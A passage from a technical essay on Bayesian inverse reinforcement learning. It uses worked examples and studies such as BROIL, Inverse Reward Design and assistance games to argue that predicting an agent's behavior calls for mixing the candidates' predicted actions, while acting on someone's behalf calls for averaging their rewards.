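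The other mistake is to average the right thing, the probabilities of the next step, but with the same weights at every step. Wherever the agent is, one candidate predicts a step left and the other a step right, so the observer always gives each direction a probability of one half. This describes a random walk, which takes nine steps on average to reach an end of the corridor. It has only a one in four chance of arriving in three steps, and a 32% chance of not having arrived after nine.

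The forecasts for the agent's position after three steps are:

| | −3 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging positions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixing afresh at every step | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Mixing whole paths | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Mixing afresh at each step can also give the wrong probability of reaching each destination. If the right-hand goal has a weight of 0.7, the random walk ends on the right 93% of the time instead of 70%.

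The mistake comes from treating the agent's steps as independent. Bajgar and colleagues assume, as is common in this field, that an expert's actions are independent given the values of the actions. But those values depend on the goal, which the observer doesn't know. A first step to the right is evidence that the goal is on the right, and therefore that the second step will also go right.

Mixing whole paths takes this into account. The observer multiplies the step probabilities together within each candidate and only then averages across candidates:

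P(path) = Σᵢ wᵢ × πᵢ(first step) × πᵢ(second step) × πᵢ(third step)

Updating the weights after every step gives the same answer as averaging the probabilities of whole sequences of steps. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the agent steps towards it with probability 0.9. The probability that the first two steps are both to the right is 0.81 if the goal is on the right and 0.01 if it is on the left, which averages 0.41. With updating, the first step to the right has probability 0.5. That step raises the weight of the right-hand goal to 0.9, so a second step to the right has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The product of 0.5 and 0.82 is again 0.41. If the weights stayed fixed, the product would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

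An observer who needs the forecast before the agent moves can simulate it. The simplest way is to pick a candidate at random according to the weights, follow its policy to the end of the path, and repeat many times. The observer must not pick a new candidate partway through a path.

The averaged reward happens to give the right prediction from the center of this corridor. If the trip ends when the agent reaches either end, and each candidate assigns 1 to its own goal and 0 to the other end, both ends have an averaged reward of 0.5. An agent that discounts later rewards will go straight to one of them. But if the agent starts one step to the right of the center, the averaged reward predicts with certainty that it will go right, because that end is closer. The mixed prediction is still one half for each end, because each candidate still predicts that the agent will go to that candidate's goal.

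### Agents that change their goals

A random walk is the correct forecast for an agent that picks a new goal at random before every step. More generally, suppose that after each step the agent draws its goal again with probability γ, with equal odds for the two ends. (This γ is not the discount factor.) The expected number of steps to an end is then

3 × (2 + γ) / (2 − γ)

This gives 3 steps if the agent never redraws its goal, 3.9 if γ = 0.25, and 9 if γ = 1.

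Baker and colleagues tested whether people think of goals as fixed or changing. Participants watched animated agents, described as aliens, move through simple mazes. In Experiment 1, 16 people saw 99 animations with three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was when the animation paused. In Experiment 2, 16 people saw a longer path and rated which goal the agent had in mind at an earlier point. In Experiment 3, 23 people saw up to four complete paths and rated which of two new paths the same agent would take from a different starting point.

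Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with four models. One assumed a single fixed goal, one allowed the goal to change, and one had a fixed goal with a possible subgoal on the way. The last looked only at the agent's latest move, which is equivalent to letting the goal change arbitrarily after every step. The average correlations with people's ratings were:

| Model | Experiment 1: current goal | Experiment 2: earlier goal | Experiment 3: future path |
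|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Fixed goal with a subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The changing-goal model did best in the first two experiments. In one animation, the agent walked around a wall instead of through a gap in it, which suggested that it was not heading for goal B. Then it turned towards B. People quickly changed their minds, but the fixed-goal model still favored A because of the earlier evidence against B. Step 4 of the procedure has the same weakness if the observer assumes that goals never change but the agent's goal changes.

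Only Experiment 3 asked people to predict behavior, so only it uses the mixed prediction. The changing-goal model did poorly there. It explained past detours as changes of goal, so it predicted more changes and "noisy, unstable behavior", much like the random walk in the corridor. The fixed-goal model always predicted the most direct path. People instead expected the agent to repeat a detour if, on earlier paths, it had gone well out of its way to pass through the same place, as the subgoal model predicted.

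So people's forecasts look like a mixture over goals that persist from one trip to the next. But a correlation with people's judgments doesn't show that the judgments are accurate, especially when the agents are animations that the experimenters designed. The experiment also didn't compare mixing with averaging the rewards.

### Choosing which door to watch

Suppose someone wants to catch the agent but can watch only one of the three doors. The chance of catching it at a given door is the probability that it opens that door under each candidate, averaged using the candidates' weights. This is the mixed prediction, so no other forecast can lead to a better choice of door, given these candidates and weights.

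When the agent is fairly reliable (β = 10), a watcher who uses the mixed prediction guards the left or right door and catches the agent 49% of the time. A watcher who uses the averaged reward guards the middle door and expects to succeed 58% of the time, but catches the agent only 1.8% of the time. Two watchers who use the mixed prediction guard the left and right doors and catch the agent 98% of the time. If they use the averaged reward, one guards the middle door and the other guards a side door, and they catch it 51% of the time. The difference is smaller when the agent is less reliable. With β = 2 and one watcher, the success rate is 36% using the mixed prediction and 28% using the averaged reward.

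Choi and Kim's alternative, using the single most probable reward function, does just as well here once someone breaks the tie between the two candidates. The watcher goes to a side door and catches the agent 49% of the time, but expects to catch it 98% of the time. That overconfidence matters if the watcher is deciding whether to pay for help.

Using only the most probable candidate reward function can also predict the wrong door. If one candidate with weight 0.4 predicts the left door and two others with weight 0.3 each predict the right door, the agent will go right 60% of the time.

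### Scoring the candidates

Step 4 of the procedure can also serve as a scoring system. Taking logarithms gives

log(new weight) = log(old weight) + log(probability the candidate gave to the action) − a constant

where the constant is the same for every candidate. A candidate gains weight when it gives the agent's actions higher probabilities than its rivals do.

The same score works for complete forecasts. A forecast's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the agent did, so lower is better. If one of the two door candidates is true and β = 10, the expected loss is 0.77 for the mixed prediction, 1.10 for a forecast that gives each door one third, and 1.53 for the prediction from the averaged reward.

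Mixing also guarantees that the mixture's total loss exceeds the best candidate's by at most −log wᵢ, where wᵢ is that candidate's starting weight. This is because the mixture's probability for a whole series of actions is a weighted sum of the candidates' probabilities, so it is at least wᵢ times the best candidate's probability. For two equally weighted candidates, the bound is 0.69, however many actions the observer watches.

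The averaged reward's loss has no such limit. If candidate 1 is true and the agent opens the left door, the loss on that one choice is 1.55 at β = 10 and 2.24 at β = 20, and it keeps growing with β. Candidate 1's own loss on the same choice is close to zero.

But the guarantee is only as good as the best candidate. Suppose the agent opens the middle door every day. Both candidates give this a probability of 0.018, so their weights never change, and the mixed prediction for the middle door stays at 0.018.

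The observer can detect the problem by checking each candidate's loss as well as comparing the candidates. Under either candidate, the probability that the agent opens the middle door twice in a row is 0.0003, so the observer should doubt both. One way to automate this check is to include a fallback candidate, an agent that chooses at random, with a small initial weight such as 0.02. The fallback's weight rises to 0.27 after the agent opens the middle door once, 0.88 after the second time, and 0.99 after the third.

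The fallback gives the middle door only one chance in three, so it isn't a good forecast either. Its high weight means the observer needs better candidates, such as an agent that pursues both goals at once.

Baker and colleagues similarly scored each model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to all the paths in an experiment. In Experiment 3, the subgoal model scored −236.5 and the changing-goal model −294.3, so the paths were about 10²⁵ times as probable under the subgoal model. The fixed-goal model came last with −457.2. In all three experiments, the model with the best score also best matched people's judgments. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose both the kind of goal to consider and the particular goal by how well it explains what they have seen.

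### Duplicate candidates

The weights can also be wrong if the observer lists the same goal twice. Suppose the list contains candidate 1, a copy of candidate 1 with 5 added to the reward for every door, and candidate 2. If each gets a weight of one third, the mixed prediction is that an optimal agent will open the left door with probability 2/3, even though nothing about the agent has changed. Watching the agent can't correct the relative weights of the original and its copy, because they always predict the same behavior.

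The averaged reward has the same problem, and the effect is stronger here. The extra copy switches its prediction from the middle door to the left door with certainty.

*LESS is More* (2020) describes a related problem in the Boltzmann model, whose probabilities depend heavily on which options the analyst lists. If two equally good paths lead to a goal, one on the left and one on the right, the model gives each a probability of 1/2. If the analyst lists two almost identical versions of the right-hand path as separate options, the model gives each of the three paths a probability of 1/3. The probability of going left falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although the agent has no new reason to go right.

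With exact copies, the observer can first give each distinct goal a weight, then divide that weight among the copies. Near-duplicates are harder to handle because candidates that behave identically in one environment can behave differently in another, as the door candidates did at the lever. If the observer groups candidates by their behavior in each new environment, the agent's probable goal will seem to change whenever the environment does.

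It is better to base the starting weights on something other than the list of reward functions. For example, an observer predicting where a taxi is going could give the airport a starting weight equal to the share of past trips that went there, regardless of how many reward functions describe that trip.

Random samples from a posterior don't need this correction. When many samples are similar, the posterior gives that region a high probability, so their number already serves as their weight. But the prior can still favor a goal merely because many reward functions express it.

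Evidence can overcome a moderate imbalance in the list of candidates. In the doors example with β = 2, opening the right door is 7.4 times as probable under candidate 2 as under candidate 1, so one such observation more than offsets listing candidate 1 twice.

### Disagreement hidden in the forecast

You can't tell from a mixed prediction why the observer is uncertain. In the corridor, a forecast of one half for each direction could come from two candidates that predict opposite directions with certainty, or from a single candidate whose agent tosses a coin at every step. The first-step forecast is the same in both cases, but after the agent takes that step, an observer with the two candidates knows where it is going, while an observer with the single candidate still doesn't.

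The difference has a standard measure. Let H be the entropy of a forecast, which is its expected loss if the forecast is correct. The part of the uncertainty that comes from disagreement among the candidates is

H(Σᵢ wᵢπᵢ) − Σᵢ wᵢH(πᵢ)

The disagreement is also how much the observer can expect to learn about the goal by watching one action. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. In the corridor, the disagreement is 1 bit for the two certain candidates and 0 for the coin tosser. For the doors, it is 0.98 bits at β = 10 but 0.34 bits at β = 2, where more of the uncertainty comes from the agent's mistakes.

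An observer should report the separate predictions and their weights along with the mixture, much as Banner and Higgs recommend for regression coefficients. This matters most when some mistakes are much worse than others.

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Its method samples reward functions from the posterior and calculates how much the robot's plan would lose under each, compared with the best plan for that reward function. It then sorts the losses and puts an upper bound on a high percentile, such as the 95th. If the bound is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations. The percentile distinguishes a plan that is slightly imperfect under every reward function from one that has the same average loss but is perfect under most and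 disastrous under a few.

This calculation brings back the problem of scale, because it compares losses under different reward functions. The paper handles this by requiring the absolute values of each reward function's coefficients to sum to one.

### The cost of solving for every candidate

Mixing predicted behavior requires the observer to solve the new environment once for every candidate reward function, rather than just once for the averaged reward. The extra computation is a disadvantage when the environment is large.

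Computing the posterior already takes a lot of work. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the original Bayesian method has to solve the environment again for every reward function it samples. Successive samples are often similar, though, so the solution for one is a good starting point for the next and may need only a few more steps. The same shortcut works when the observer solves the new environment.

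The observer also doesn't need every sample. With N independent samples, the standard error of any mixed probability is at most 0.5/√N, so 100 samples bring it down to 0.05 or less, however many reward functions are possible. Samples from the usual algorithms are correlated, so the observer should take them from well-separated points in the run. Rare goals require more samples, because a goal with a weight of 0.01 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 samples.

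Mandyam and colleagues avoid most of the solving by using a second dataset, which records the behavior of agents with known reward functions. They estimate how probable an action is under a new reward function from what agents with similar reward functions did in similar situations. They tested this in grid worlds and on a sepsis treatment task. If the second dataset doesn't already exist, the work shifts to producing it. For a forecast in a new environment, the data would also have to come from that environment or one very much like it.

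### What researchers have tested

No published study seems to have compared mixed predictions with predictions from the posterior mean reward for the same agents and data. Choi and Kim came closest by comparing the mean with the most probable reward function, but they did not include mixing.

One reason may be that researchers usually want a single reward function. According to *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, most non-Bayesian methods can also be seen as searches for the most probable reward function, with different priors and measures of fit.

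An exception is *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018), which models an expert as pursuing different subgoals in different parts of the environment. To predict the expert's action in a given state, the method averages over all the ways of dividing up the states and assigning subgoals to them, weighting each by its posterior probability. This applies steps 2 and 3 of the procedure to subgoals. After the averaging, the observer can reduce the resulting distribution to a single forecast by choosing the most probable action.

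In *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (2009), Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues predict where people will walk so that robots can reach their destinations without disrupting people's movements. They assume that people walk efficiently towards an intended destination, and they learn the cost of a route from features of the environment. Because the costs depend on features instead of particular locations, the model can also make predictions in rearranged or entirely different environments. They report a measured improvement, which is evidence for predicting people from their goals but doesn't isolate the benefit of mixing.

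The work on language models has the same gap. Bou and colleagues used both procedures, but for different purposes, and did not test which better predicts what a model will write.

Researchers could test these methods directly by training agents on known reward functions, letting an observer watch them in one environment, and then moving them to another where the candidate reward functions predict different behavior. They could then compare the losses of forecasts from the mixture, the averaged reward and the most probable reward function. If the agents' goals came from the observer's prior and the agents behaved as the observer's model assumes, the mixture would be mathematically guaranteed to have the lowest expected loss. The experiment would be informative when those assumptions fail, for instance when the observer has the wrong β or the true goal isn't among the candidates.

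## When the averaged reward is the right tool

Suppose the person in front of the three doors asks the observer to open one for them. The candidates and weights are the same as before, but the observer now has to pick the door that will be worth most to the person, without knowing their goal, rather than predict what the person would do.

On average, the middle door is worth 0.6 to the person and each of the others is worth 0.5. The middle door is therefore the best one for an observer to open on the person's behalf, even though it is the one the person is least likely to open. An observer who acted on the mixed prediction, tossing a coin between left and right, would get the person only 0.5 on average.

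Ramachandran and Amir distinguish two similar tasks. In reward learning, the observer wants the reward function itself, for example to model an opponent at poker. In apprenticeship learning, the observer watches an expert to decide how to act. They recommend the posterior mean for reward learning when the observer cares about squared error, but as the doors example shows, the mean can still be a poor basis for predicting an opponent. Their argument for using the mean in apprenticeship learning is much stronger.

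### Why the mean reward gives the best plan

A policy and an environment together determine how often the agent can expect to visit each state, with later visits discounted. Write d(s′) for this discounted number of visits to state s′ under policy π. The policy's expected total reward is then

V^π(R) = Σ d(s′) R(s′)

which is linear in R. Taking the mean over the candidates gives

E[V^π(R)] = Σ d(s′) E[R(s′)] = V^π(E[R])

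The left side is the policy's expected total reward averaged over the possible goals, which is what the observer wants to maximize. The right side is the same policy's expected total under the mean reward. The two sides are equal for every policy, so a policy that is optimal for the mean reward also maximizes the observer's objective.

Ramachandran and Amir state their theorem in terms of policy loss, the difference between what the best policy for the true reward would earn and what the chosen policy earns. The observer's choice doesn't affect what the best policy would earn, so minimizing the expected loss is the same as maximizing the chosen policy's expected total reward.

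They calculate a loss for every starting state and combine the losses with a p-norm, the p-th root of the sum of their p-th powers. They claim the result for every p, but it holds in general only for p = 1, where the norm is just the sum of the losses, or for a single starting state. Suppose there are two starting states and two equally likely candidates. Under each candidate, the best policy for the mean reward loses 1 from one starting state and nothing from the other. A rival policy loses 1 from one starting state and 1.1 from the other under the first candidate, and nothing under the second. The rival's expected loss is higher with p = 1 (1.05 against 1) but lower with p = 2 (0.74 against 1). The practical advice still holds, because an observer who wants the most reward on average cares about the sum.

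The mean reward is right here and wrong for prediction because the steps come in a different order. An agent that knows its own goal picks the best door for that goal, so an observer predicting its behavior averages over the choices that each possible goal would lead to. An observer acting for someone else has to pick one door before knowing the goal, so it averages the rewards first and then chooses.

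The guarantee holds on average over the observer's posterior, so it is consistent with Choi and Kim's finding that, for particular true rewards, the mean reward function often led to greater loss than the most probable one.

Some methods for designing robots rely on the theorem directly. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a designer writes a separate reward function for each training environment instead of one that works in all of them. The robot infers a posterior over the true reward from these functions, assuming that each depends only on the true reward and the environment it was written for. It then plans with the posterior mean.

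Results on Atari games are more mixed. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) tests Bayesian REX, a method that infers a posterior over rewards from preferences between recorded stretches of play, without seeing the game's score. For each of five games, the paper compares a policy trained on the mean reward with one trained on the most probable reward. The policy trained on the most probable reward earned the higher true score on four of the games, but the one trained on the mean still beat the best demonstration on every game except Beam Rider.

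A later version, in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), drew 200,000 samples from the posterior. It beat the best demonstration on all five games and beat T-REX, a related method that finds a single best-fitting reward, on three. But five games with one true score each can't test a claim about averages over a posterior, and the training algorithm may not find the best policy for either method's reward.

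### What the scale means when acting

The theorem also needs a common scale, because rescaling one candidate can change which door has the highest average.

An observer who only wants to forecast behavior can avoid this problem by averaging predictions, but one who has to act can't. Opening the middle door instead of the left lowers the person's reward by 0.4 under candidate 1 and raises it by 0.6 under candidate 2. Any choice between the two doors implies a view about how those amounts compare. Normalizing each candidate produces numbers that can be compared, but it gives no reason to believe the comparison is correct.

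A better way is to find something the person values equally under either candidate, such as money. Suppose the person would pay up to $10 for the left door instead of the right under candidate 1, and up to $10 for the right door instead of the left under candidate 2. If a dollar matters equally to them under both candidates, the two candidates' rewards are on a common scale.

### Caution about the goal

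If the middle door's worth drops to 0.3 under both candidates, the left and right doors have the highest mean reward, at 0.5 each. But each has an even chance of being worth nothing, so a cautious observer might prefer the certain 0.3.

Whether that caution is reasonable depends on what the numbers measure. If the observer got them from choices between lotteries, a worth of 0.3 means the person would give up the middle door for any chance above 30% of getting their favorite. The numbers already include the person's attitude to gambling, so extra caution would count it twice. But observers seldom have such data, and they may want to be cautious because their weights could be wrong.

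*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that will travel over dirt and grass. The robot treats her function as evidence about what she wants. It gives a possible true reward function more weight if following Alice's function in the training environment leads to behavior that would score highly under it. Training involves no lava, so any reward for lava fits this evidence equally well, but 5% of the squares in the test maps are lava.

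If the possible rewards for lava are spread evenly around zero, their mean is zero, and a robot that plans with the mean will drive straight through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximizing expected reward ignores the uncertainty they inferred. They instead sample reward functions from the posterior and choose the path whose lowest reward across the samples is highest. In simple maps with a feature for each type of terrain, this reliably kept the robot off the lava. They acknowledge that the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

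Another problem with planning for the worst case is that the choice depends on where each candidate's zero is, which isn't true of planning with the mean. With the middle door worth 0.3, the worst cases are 0 for the left door, 0.3 for the middle and 0 for the right, so the middle door is best. Subtracting 1 from all of candidate 1's rewards makes the left door worth 0 under both candidates. The worst cases become 0, −0.7 and −1, so the left door is now best. In this example, whichever door the observer sets to zero under both candidates has the best worst case.

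Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore compared each path with a reference. They tried the robot's initial state, the average features of its behavior in training, and a measure of the total reward available. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. They expect the best reference to vary with the situation.

A better prior could produce some of the same caution as risk-averse planning. Suppose Alice thinks that unfamiliar terrain has a 10% chance of giving a reward of −100 and otherwise gives 0. The mean reward is −10, so a robot planning with the mean will avoid the terrain if the detour reduces its reward by less than 10. The robot may seem averse to risk when it is just acting on a belief that surprises are more often very bad than very good.

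Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, offer a compromise between the mean and the worst case. Their method, BROIL, chooses the policy that maximizes

λ × E[V^π(R)] + (1 − λ) × CVaR[V^π(R)]

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average over the worst few percent of the posterior, such as the worst 5%. Setting λ = 1 gives the optimal policy for the mean reward, and lower values of λ give more weight to the bad cases. With samples from the posterior, the problem becomes a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

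Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on a factory machine that ages through four stages. Replacing parts is expensive, while doing nothing is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive, especially when the machine is old. The policy never replaces parts when λ = 1, but when λ = 0 it sometimes replaces them in the second and third stages and always does in the fourth. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved the worst cases while only slightly reducing expected reward.

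In the doors example, suppose someone locks the right door. The left door scores λ × 0.5, because its worst case is 0, and the middle door scores 0.3. BROIL picks the left door if λ is above 0.6 and the middle door if it is below.

Once the right door is unlocked, BROIL can use a coin toss to choose between left and right, which has an expected worth of 0.5 under each candidate. By BROIL's measure the coin toss carries no risk, so it beats the middle door at every λ. The person still has an even chance of getting nothing. BROIL protects against being wrong about the goal but not against bad luck with the coin, so it wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted the certain 0.3.

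Another version of BROIL subtracts the demonstrator's total reward under each candidate before applying the formula. The result no longer depends on where each candidate's zero is, because adding a constant to a candidate's rewards changes both totals equally. It still depends on scale. In a grid where the demonstrator had walked around some red squares, this version avoided red completely at λ = 0, while the policy for the mean reward took a shortcut through it. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends BROIL to reinforcement learning. The extended version does much better than other imitation methods when a few demonstrations leave the reward very ambiguous.

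The posterior can also expose a plan that looks good only on average. In Beam Rider, a player who has just been shot faces no new enemies until they move, so doing nothing keeps them alive for tens of thousands of frames without scoring. The Bayesian REX posterior favored long games, so it gave this strategy a high mean reward, but the strategy's estimated reward near the bottom of the posterior was very negative. Adding the strategy to the data as a badly ranked example produced a new posterior without this flaw.

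### When the observer can ask

With the middle door back at 0.6, an observer who can ask the person which goal they have will open the right door for them every time, which is worth 1. Asking therefore beats opening the middle door if it costs less than 0.4. In general, a truthful answer that settles the goal is worth

Σ wᵢ V*(Rᵢ) − V*(Σ wᵢRᵢ)

The observer's gain from learning the goal exactly equals the gap in the inequality. That gap also makes the averaged reward's forecast wrong, as when it undervalued the two-door corridor.

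No single averaged reward can represent this gain. If the observer's reward function stays the same whatever the person answers, the answer can't change which door is best, so asking only lowers the expected reward. The gain also depends on how reliable the answers are. Asking is worth 0.3 if the person is correct 90% of the time, and nothing if they are correct 60% of the time or less, because the observer should then open the middle door whatever they say.

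Researchers model these problems as assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines these as games in which a human and an assistant share one reward function that only the human knows. Most earlier work used small grids with about ten or fewer possible rewards, while the environment in *AssistanceZero* has about 10⁴⁰⁰.

The assistant in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps a posterior over the human's possible goals and updates it after each of the human's actions. The mean reward under the current posterior is the right value for an immediate action, but a good plan also takes into account that the posterior will change as the assistant learns more.

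*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this approach to conversations. The reward is the outcome's value to the user minus penalties for reading questions, writing answers and receiving the wrong help. The user can set these penalties, so an assistant can ask someone in a hurry fewer questions.

Sometimes the assistant can't ask what the true reward is but expects to find out later. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) considers an agent that learns nothing about it until a certain time and then learns it completely. Its best policy trades off the reward it expects now against its ability to pursue many possible rewards later.

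In the two-corridor example, suppose the observer has to choose a corridor now, and the person will reveal their goal with probability p before the observer opens a door. The corridor to the left and right doors is worth 1 if the person reveals their goal and 0.5 if they don't, which averages to 0.5 + 0.5p. It is better than the corridor to the middle door, which is worth 0.6, when p is above 0.2. But an observer who plans with the mean reward goes to the middle door whatever p is.

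Uncertainty about what the person would do isn't enough to justify a question. If the middle door's worth is raised to 0.99 under both candidates, the candidates still disagree completely about which door the person would open, but asking is worth only 0.01.

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to a robot that asks for help. The robot computes the percentile bound from the hospital-robot example for each state separately and asks what to do in the state where the bound is highest. It stops asking once the bound is below a set threshold in every state. In one grid, a method that asks where the expert's action is most uncertain used its second question on a state next to a blue square. Every route from that state crossed blue, so the answer couldn't improve the plan. The risk-aware robot asked about a state next to a yellow square.

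Asking is relevant to the theorem only if it reveals something about the reward. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, study agents that know less about the environment than the experts they learn from. In their example, opening one door reveals gold and gives a reward of 10, while opening the other reveals a tiger and gives −100. The expert knows where the gold is and goes straight to it. An imitator without that knowledge sees the expert open each door half the time, copies this, and gets −45 on average, ignoring discounting. An agent that first listens for the tiger, which reduces its reward by 1, gets 9 if its hearing is perfect.

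This agent can plan with the posterior mean reward throughout, because it gets no more information about the reward after the demonstrations. It learns about the doors by listening, and it needs only a fixed reward function to work out that listening is worth the penalty. But the expert never listens, so the agent can't learn the size of that penalty from the demonstrations. Vuorio and colleagues have the designer supply it as a prior.

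### Averaging over every reward that fits

The theorem takes the weights as given. An observer who knows only that many reward functions fit the expert's behavior, and so weights them all equally, still favors some behaviors over others, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) show in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*.

In their problem, an expert demonstrates a task in one environment and a learner has to do it in another, possibly with a limit on some cost. Some existing methods pick any reward function that fits, which they consider too optimistic. Others minimize the worst possible loss, which can be too conservative and is generally hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli minimize the average loss over the reward functions r that fit, each with weight w(r):

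∫ w(r) [max_π V^π(r) − V^π′(r)] dr

Here π′ is the learner's policy, both policies must respect the cost limit, and the values are those in the new environment. The term max_π V^π(r) is the same whatever the learner does, so only the average of V^π′(r) matters, and that is linear in r. The best π′ is therefore the best policy within the cost limit for the centroid,

∫ w(r) r dr

which is the averaged reward for a continuum of candidates, apart from a constant factor.

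For the weights, Ramachandran and Amir proposed a uniform distribution over all reward functions with values between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli test it on an environment with two states and two actions in each. In state 1, the agent can stay or move to state 2. In state 2, both actions keep it there. There are four deterministic policies, so a distribution that was neutral about behavior would make each of them optimal with probability 1/4. Under the uniform distribution, that probability approaches 1/6 for each policy that stays in state 1 as the discount factor approaches 1.

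This happens because an agent that stays in state 1 collects the same reward repeatedly, while an agent that moves to state 2 can choose the better of two. If all three rewards come from the same distribution, staying is best only a third of the time. The two policies that stay therefore get probability 1/6 each, and the two that move get 1/3 each. The observer has unintentionally assumed that the expert will probably move. Listing one candidate goal twice creates the same kind of unintended assumption.

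Lazzati and Metelli replace the limit on rewards with limits on the value of each state and on how much the agent would lose by choosing each action. Spreading the weight evenly within these limits makes every deterministic policy equally likely and gives a simple formula for the centroid.

The formula follows from the way a fitting reward function splits into potential shaping and the loss from each action. State values are as likely to be positive as negative, so the shaping averages to zero. The loss is zero for the expert's own action and has the same average for every other action. After rescaling, the centroid gives 1 to the action the expert took in each visited state and 0 to the alternatives. For a Boltzmann expert who visits every state, it is

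log(π(a | s) / max_b π(b | s))

where π is the expert's policy. In the original environment, planning with the centroid is as good as planning with the expert's true reward.

The learner can estimate the centroid from recordings alone. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, log(n/δ) / p recordings are enough, where n is the number of states the expert visits, δ is the acceptable chance of error, and p is the probability that a recording includes the least-visited of those states. With 100 states, a 5% chance of error and p = 0.1, the learner needs at most 77 recordings.

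But this centroid reflects the expert's actions much more than their goal. In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, the new environment reverses the controls, so pressing left moves the agent right. The learner tries to repeat the expert's actions. That could be correct if the expert liked pressing those buttons, but an expert who wanted to reach a place would now press the opposite ones. The formula is optimal on average for the chosen weights, but those weights contain no information about which goal is more plausible.

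Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that other researchers found that a similar reward, the logarithm of the expert's policy, can fail in new environments. Their method also works only when the states are few enough to list. Weights that are neutral in the original environment may not be neutral in the new one.

The estimated centroid gives every action the same reward in states that the expert never visited, so it would not help an observer who had watched only the lever choose among the three doors. Candidates 1 and 2 do lead to a recommendation of the middle door, but only because the observer started with some idea of what the person might want.

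## When an agent pursues several goals at once

So far, only the observer has had a reason to choose the middle door as a compromise, but some agents compromise too. A driver may want both to arrive early and to avoid accidents. An agent at the doors may want what is behind both the left and right doors, and take the middle one because it offers some of each. If the agent's reward function is half of candidate 1 plus half of candidate 2, it equals the averaged reward function, and the middle door is the right prediction.

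An observer should account for this possibility by adding the trade-off agent to the list as candidate 3, with its own weight. Predicting from the average of the reward functions of candidates 1 and 2 instead treats the trade-off agent as certain and the two single-goal agents as impossible, whatever the evidence.

### The trade-off agent as a third candidate

Suppose the observer gives the trade-off agent a weight of 0.2 and each single-goal candidate 0.4, and all three are fairly reliable (β = 10). The mixed prediction is then 0.435 for the left door, 0.13 for the middle and 0.435 for the right.

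The trade-off agent opens the middle door with probability 0.576, while the other two agents each open it with probability 0.018. If the observed agent opens that door, the evidence therefore favors the trade-off agent by 32 to 1, and its weight rises from 0.2 to 0.89. A second choice of the middle door raises the weight above 0.99. If the observed agent's first choice is the left door instead, the weight falls from 0.2 to 0.10.

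Even if the extra candidate is wrong, including it raises the forecast's total loss above that of the two-candidate mixture by at most −log 0.8, or 0.22, however long the observer watches. Leaving it out when it is right adds much more loss, because the two-candidate mixture loses 4.0 every time the agent opens the middle door.

The halves in the trade-off agent's reward function measure how much the agent wants each thing, although they look like the observer's weights. Each new observation changes the observer's weights, and so the averaged reward, but not what the agent wants. Two observers who have watched the agent on different days may also have different averages, which can't both be its reward function.

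Many of the reward functions that researchers infer already include trade-offs, because they are weighted sums of features such as speed and safety.

A trade-off agent also has a true exchange rate between its goals. An optimal agent whose reward is w times candidate 1 plus (1 − w) times candidate 2 opens the middle door only if w is between 0.4 and 0.6. An observer can find such an agent's w by gradually lowering the middle door's worth under both candidates. The agent switches to another door when the middle door's worth falls below the larger of w and 1 − w, and the door it switches to shows which goal counts for more. If w is outside 0.4 to 0.6, the agent opens the same door as a single-goal agent from the start, so a choice of the left door doesn't prove that the agent has only one goal.

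A choice of the middle door doesn't prove a trade-off either. The agent may like the middle door and care about nothing else. To find out, the observer could put the contents of both side doors behind one door. If the rewards are additive, that door is worth 1 to the trade-off agent, which will choose it over the middle door, worth 0.6. An agent that likes the middle door for its own sake will still choose it.

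### Telling a trade-off from switching

An agent can also have several goals and pursue them one at a time. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, give the example of a driver who wants to get to the store safely one day and is rushing to a meeting on another. For agents that make no mistakes, the three cases differ as follows:

| | First choice | Ten choices |
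|---|---|---|
| One goal, unknown to the observer | Left or right, with equal odds | All left or all right |
| A fixed trade-off | Middle | All middle |
| A goal drawn at random each time | Left or right, with equal odds | All on one side once in 512 |

An observer would make the same forecast for the first choice of a single-goal agent and a randomly switching agent, so the observer needs repeated choices to tell them apart. The randomly switching agent has a 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/512 chance of choosing the same side ten times in a row, since the ten choices can all be left or all be right.

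Mistakes hardly weaken this test if the agent is fairly reliable. At β = 10, a single-goal agent makes ten choices on the same side with probability 0.83, and a randomly switching agent does so with probability 0.0016, so the odds favor a single goal by about 512 to 1. Evidence for random switching accumulates even faster, since one left choice and one right choice favor it over a single goal by about 5,500 to 1.

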